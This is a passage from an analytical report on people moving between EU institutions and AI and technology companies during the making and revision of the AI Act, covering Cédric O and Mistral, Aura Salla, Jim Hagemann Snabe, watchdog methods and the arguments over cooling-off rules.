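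Parliament gave way only in part. The three governments had asked for self-regulation but got binding duties, and O was still complaining about the computing-power threshold in 2026. He told the inquiry that developers above it must ask for authorisation, but the Act requires them to notify the Commission. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had also come to Europe to lobby on the Act, which makes any one company's role harder to isolate.

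O most likely helped a campaign that would have existed without him. Mistral's later conduct supports this. In August 2026, two and a half years after he stopped advising it, the company was lobbying in Germany for national rules that would apply the Act with little bureaucracy and in a way friendly to innovation, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026). Internal notes from the Élysée or the economy ministry could overturn this conclusion if they showed that officials changed France's position after O spoke to them.

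### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, two months after the political deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train its models and distribute them on Microsoft's servers. The partnership was awkward for Mistral, which had asked for lighter rules in the name of European independence. O's advisory role ended in the same month, though no public evidence links the two events.

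Green MEPs asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, in breach of the rules on transparency and conflicts of interest. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi had already asked whether Mistral's deal with Microsoft was being prepared during the AI Act negotiations. Many people involved in the talks had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work".

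Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the investment talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024) pointed out in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that this period overlapped with Mistral's campaign to soften the Act. The talks would have been relevant to anyone who heard Mistral argue for European sovereignty in late 2023.

The overlap does not prove that Microsoft directed or paid for the lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose rules on models, and Microsoft could avoid lobbying itself once a more sympathetic company was making the same case. The outcome also fits poorly with the theory that Mistral was a front for Microsoft, because the one system above the threshold belonged to OpenAI, Microsoft's most important AI partner. But Parliament's version would have placed more obligations on OpenAI than the final text did, so Microsoft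 still gained from the compromise.

The Commission announced that it would look into whether the partnership broke competition law. That is a separate question from whether Mistral had concealed whom it was lobbying for. Corporate Europe Observatory's report includes no response from O or Mistral to the accusation.

### The Burgalat case

O also sued a critic for defamation over remarks made on the television channel BFM Business. The Paris criminal court acquitted the critic, Bertrand Burgalat, president of the French record industry association SNEP, on 27 March 2026. *The Cédric O vs. Bertrand Burgalat Trial* (Szczepanski, 2026) places the case within a wider conflict between the cultural industries and generative AI developers.

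A defendant in a French defamation case can be acquitted by proving that the statement was true, by showing good faith, or because the words did not allege a precise enough fact. Only a finding of truth would bear on O's conduct, so the acquittal alone does not mean the court found that he behaved improperly. O could appeal the first-instance judgment only over damages, and no appeal appears to be public.

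## Other moves, and how watchdogs find and count them

Cédric O's move was easy to spot because he was a former minister who argued in public against rules that affected his company. A policy officer who leaves the AI Office for a developer's Brussels team may go unnoticed, and the Commission does not publish decisions about moves at that level. Watchdogs piece such cases together from records kept for other purposes, so their figures count only the moves they could find and do not measure how often people move.

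### How to trace a move

The Commission's yearly list of former senior officials' new jobs is the natural starting point, but it covers only directors-general and directors. It can also be slow. An early edition of nine cases came out more than a year after the decisions, as Corporate Europe Observatory complained at the time. The list also leaves out anyone who never asked for permission. The group's *That revolving door just keeps on spinning* describes two case handlers from the Commission's competition department who joined the consultancy Avisa Partners. The group says neither had authorisation until it raised their cases with the Commission.

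A researcher can also start from the company. The Transparency Register listed 17,269 organisations in May 2026, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026). An entry gives an organisation's lobbying budget and the names of people with passes to enter Parliament, but not where those people used to work. The researcher has to look up each name, usually on LinkedIn, where people write their own profiles and can leave out a job or a date.

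LobbyFacts, a website run by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, lists Parliament pass holders back to 2012, so a search can still find a lobbyist whose pass has expired. But nobody needs a pass to lobby the Commission or a national ministry. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the technology industry had 890 lobbyists in Brussels and 437 Parliament passes, so a search of passes alone would miss roughly half of the lobbyists.

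Published ethics opinions are the best source on the conditions attached to a move, because they describe the old job, the new job and the limits imposed. They exist for former commissioners whose new work relates to their old portfolio and for some French ministers, but there are almost none for ordinary EU officials.

Press reports are faster but favour well-known people, and they can be hard to check once others repeat them. In September 2026, the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) posted on social media that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to two British prime ministers, had joined Anthropic to run government affairs everywhere outside North America. The post quotes a report without naming it. That territory includes the EU, but Clifford held British office after Brexit.

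Requests for official documents can reveal what a lobbyist asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* used them to obtain the minutes of a March 2023 meeting between Microsoft and the Commission, and position papers that companies had sent to the Swedish government. One was a 134-page table in which Meta set its preferred wording beside the texts of the three EU institutions. Individual MEPs have no duty to release documents about their meetings, and an institution can refuse a request on privacy grounds.

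### What Corporate Europe Observatory records

Corporate Europe Observatory's *RevolvingDoorWatch* is a public database of commissioners, MEPs and officials who took lobbying or industry jobs, and of lobbyists who took jobs in EU institutions. It gives each person's old and new employer, policy area and date of move. The group adds cases that it considers a risk and invites tips from the public, so the database has no fixed threshold for inclusion and can't be used to calculate a rate. Some entries only loosely fit this description, including a former NATO secretary general and a commissioner who became Ukraine's business ombudsman.

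The technology entries include a copyright adviser who went to Google in 2012, a competition official who went to Apple in 2014, and Robert Madelin, a former head of the Commission's digital department who set up a consultancy in 2016. As of September 2025, the newest entry in the database was from March 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the lack of AI cases there is not evidence that there were none. By contrast, in August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a US watchdog group, launched a list of former Biden administration officials with ties to the AI industry, and it was still updating the list in September (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*).

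Corporate Europe Observatory's broadest count of job moves in technology, *The revolving door* (2022), predates ChatGPT. It covered everyone who held, or had ever held, a Parliament pass for Google or Meta. It found that 79 per cent of Google's lobbyists and 71 per cent of Meta's had previously worked for a public body at EU or national level. In 13 cases the person had moved within two years.

Those percentages are less alarming than they sound, because the count includes anyone who had spent at least two months in a public job, including interns. A former trainee in Parliament counts the same as a former director. The 13 quick moves are more informative, but they don't show how senior the people were either.

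The group's recent statistics cover lobbying spending. In October 2025, it and LobbyControl calculated that the technology industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Euronews reported that ten organisations accounted for €49 million of this. In June 2026, LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* ranked technology as the biggest-spending sector, ahead of energy and chemicals. The group's work on job moves in 2026 has consisted of campaigns against the appointments of Aura Salla and Jim Hagemann Snabe.

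### From the Commission to Microsoft

Nicholas Banasevic was a senior antitrust official at the Commission and later took a senior job at Microsoft dealing with competition and regulation. In February 2025, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's approval of the move (Armangau, *From Brussels to Microsoft*, 2025).

The European Ombudsman's decision that November names neither the official nor the company, but the job it describes matches Banasevic's. The official had first joined a global law firm, and the Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken measures to keep the person away from related files there. MLex's *EU Commission handled antitrust official's move to law firm properly, Ombudsman rules* (2025) adds that the decision confirmed the Commission's "robust approach". Joining a law firm first makes a later move to a company harder to police, because the two-year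 notification period keeps running while the person is at the firm.

These accounts do not link Banasevic to the AI Act. Microsoft is a major AI company, but a competition official would have been useful to it even before it sold AI models. The case also provides little evidence of how many AI Office staff or AI Act negotiators have joined developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### From Meta to Parliament

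Aura Salla has moved from public office to industry and back. She held posts at the Commission between 2014 and 2020, on subjects including disinformation and election interference, and then joined Meta, where she became head of EU affairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, she started at Meta within three months of leaving the Commission, while her request for authorisation was still pending. The Commission approved the request a month later. She has sat in Parliament for the EPP since 2024.

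Parliament's choice of who leads on a law is more open to criticism than a lobbyist's election. No rule could reasonably stop a lobbyist from standing, and Finnish voters could find out where Salla had worked. In early 2026 Salla became lead negotiator for the industry committee on the digital omnibus, the package that also contained the amendments to the AI Act. In a letter, Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, seven campaign groups asked Parliament to withdraw the appointment. They say the code of conduct required her to declare her work for Meta as a potential conflict of interest, and that she failed to do so.

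If that is right, it is a clear lapse that anyone can check against the declaration, but it doesn't show that she favoured Meta. The package also covers data protection and online privacy, so her role on it doesn't prove that she handled the changes to the AI Act. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* ranks her 13th among MEPs for meetings with American companies, but a lead negotiator on digital law would attract them whatever her previous job.

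Dóra Dávid, a Hungarian MEP, came to Parliament in 2024 from Meta's legal staff. She rejected the label "revolving door" and told Euronews that she had applied through an open competition and represented Hungarians, "not a particular company". She took her seat after Parliament had approved the AI Act, so she did not vote on the original law.

### The Siemens chairman as AI envoy

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. He will serve until 31 March 2027 as an unpaid special adviser to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, and will write a report with recommendations. He remains chairman of Siemens' supervisory board. The announcement, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, gives him a wide brief that includes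 data centres, chips, large language models and how innovation fits with EU law.

The timing was awkward because on 7 May negotiators had agreed to move much industrial AI, such as systems built into machinery, from the AI Act to machinery law. Siemens had lobbied hard for the Act's rollback, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. "They fought hard against AI rules for themselves," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who had worked on the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that forty-one centre-left MEPs also questioned the choice.

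A week after the appointment, four watchdog groups asked the Commission to revoke it. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), cites the rule that a commissioner must ensure an adviser's duties don't conflict with outside activities. Besides Siemens, it lists:

- shares worth over $4 million in C3.ai, an American AI software company
- a board seat and shares in Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment for data centres
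- a board seat at Temasek, a Singaporean investment fund with holdings in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba

The Commission replies that it assessed the risk thoroughly beforehand and found no conflict, and that Snabe has expertise "not immediately available to the same extent" among its own staff. Snabe agreed to suspend his seats on C3.ai's board and Google Cloud's advisory board. Christophe Fouquet, who runs the chip-equipment maker ASML, complained that when someone from industry offered to help, "the only way we reward that decision" was with an accusation, as quoted in *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (2026).

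The watchdogs have the better argument about the safeguards. If the C3.ai board seat was enough of a problem to suspend, it is hard to see why over $4 million of shares in the same company is not also a problem. Snabe's being unpaid does not resolve the worry, which is about what he might gain elsewhere. The Commission may have good answers, but it has not disclosed them. Eunews (2026) reports that a spokesperson promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but declined to describe them, citing data protection. *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August the Commission told MEPs it could not release documents from its assessment, again citing privacy.

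There is less evidence about Snabe's conduct. He became envoy four weeks after the deal on industrial AI, so he can't have secured it in that role. *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he advised commissioners to use AI to raise productivity and not to chase American and Chinese models. That advice suits Siemens, but someone who owns no shares could also give it.

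The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September and asked the Commission to answer the watchdogs, who had heard nothing since June (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). Snabe's mandate may well run out before any recommendation could take effect.

| Person | Move | Dates | Known link to the AI Act | Conditions or reply | Source |
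|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Banasevic | Commission antitrust official to Microsoft | At Microsoft by February 2025 | None | Ombudsman found no maladministration in a case that matches his | Armangau |
| Dóra Dávid | Meta lawyer to MEP | Joined Meta in 2023, Parliament in 2024 | None | Says she does not represent a company | Euronews |
| Aura Salla | Meta's head of EU affairs to MEP | Joined Meta in 2020, Parliament in 2024 | Lead negotiator on the digital omnibus package in 2026 | No approval needed to become an MEP | Transparency International EU |
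| Jim Hagemann Snabe | Siemens chairman to Commission envoy, keeping both roles | June 2026 to March 2027 | Siemens lobbied to narrow the Act | Suspended two board roles; Commission denies a conflict | European Commission |

### What the meeting counts measure

Critics of the revolving door often quote figures on lobby meetings. In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 (about 87 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The organisation's later report on Mistral and Aleph Alpha put the industry share for 2023 at 78 per cent. The figures probably differ because the earlier study came out before the year had ended.

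Industry's share was lower in Parliament, at 185 of 277 meetings, or two-thirds. The researchers counted the meetings that MEPs had registered up to 12 October 2023 with a description that mentioned AI. This would miss any meeting that an MEP had not registered or had labelled only "digital policy".

These measures of access don't show anyone's previous job. A company whose lobbyists had never held office would raise industry's share just as much as one that had hired a former commissioner. A high share doesn't prove favouritism either, because companies that a law will regulate have more reason than anyone else to ask for meetings. To test for favouritism, a researcher would need to know whose requests officials turned down.

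### The 528 French cases

*Portes tournantes*, by the Observatoire des multinationales, a French research group that studies large companies, counts 528 people who moved between the public and private sectors in France from January 2022 to January 2025. The group drew the cases from the political newsletter *Contexte Pouvoirs*, leaving out moves that concerned EU institutions, and from the HATVP's published opinions. Of these people, 78 per cent moved from the public to the private sector. Nine people moved to or from non-governmental organisations and three to or from the social economy. The other 98 per cent moved to or from for-profit firms. The group says that 71 per cent of those who left public office went into lobbying.

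The sample can't be used to calculate the rate at which French officials leave for companies, because it includes only people who moved, not those who could have moved but stayed. The selection also biases the results, since a newsletter for political professionals is more likely to report on an adviser who becomes a lobbyist than one who becomes a teacher. Ministers' advisers make up more than two-thirds of the sample, partly because France changed governments so often in those years. The group acknowledges that the sample is incomplete and over-represents advisers.

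An older study, Transparency International EU's *Access all areas*, traced the careers of all 485 MEPs and 27 commissioners who had served in the previous term and since left, so it could calculate what share went to organisations that lobby. Without a list of the officials who worked on the AI Act, it would be hard to do the same for them.

### What a connection is worth

The best evidence that connections have a market value comes from the United States. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied the revenue of Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. Those who had worked for a senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue on average when the senator left office, and the loss was immediate and lasting. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so the drop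 is a good estimate of what clients had been paying for their connection to the senator.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar result in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). They found that when politicians moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to them tended to move to the new subject too. Connections also earned lobbyists a more consistent premium than expertise did.

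Both studies support the suspicion that companies hire former insiders partly for their contacts. But they measure what clients pay, and clients can overpay for access that has no effect. They also concern Congress, where a single senator can block or amend a bill more easily than any one official in Brussels can.

### The case for letting people move

The simplest argument for letting people move between the public and private sectors is their right to work. This matters most for junior staff and people on temporary contracts, who can't wait two years for their next salary. A government that made it too hard to leave would also find it harder to recruit engineers, who have other offers. The watchdog Transparency International EU accepts that exchanging people and knowledge between the sectors can bring "very positive results".

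Observatoire des multinationales doesn't object to ordinary career changes either. It objects to moves by people with real power, partly because large companies can afford to hire former senior officials while unions and small associations mostly can't, which gives the companies more contacts and inside knowledge. It also argues that once such moves become common, almost every official will deal with a company where a former colleague works. It dismisses the claim that mobility brings "real life" into government, because nearly all the moves are between senior jobs.

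The argument from scarce expertise is strong when an AI Office needs people who have trained large models. It is weaker for a lobbying job, where the person takes knowledge from the state to the company. It is also weaker for Snabe, because the Commission could have asked for his advice in a public hearing, where Siemens' competitors and critics could have answered him.

Corporate Europe Observatory and its allies in the ALTER-EU campaign want cooling-off periods of three years for commissioners and the most senior officials, and two years for other officials. That seems reasonable for a director with a pension and many contacts. But two years is a long time for a 30-year-old engineer whose AI Office contract has ended, because the field changes every few months. A ban on lobbying former colleagues would deal with most of the risk and restrict the engineer much less.
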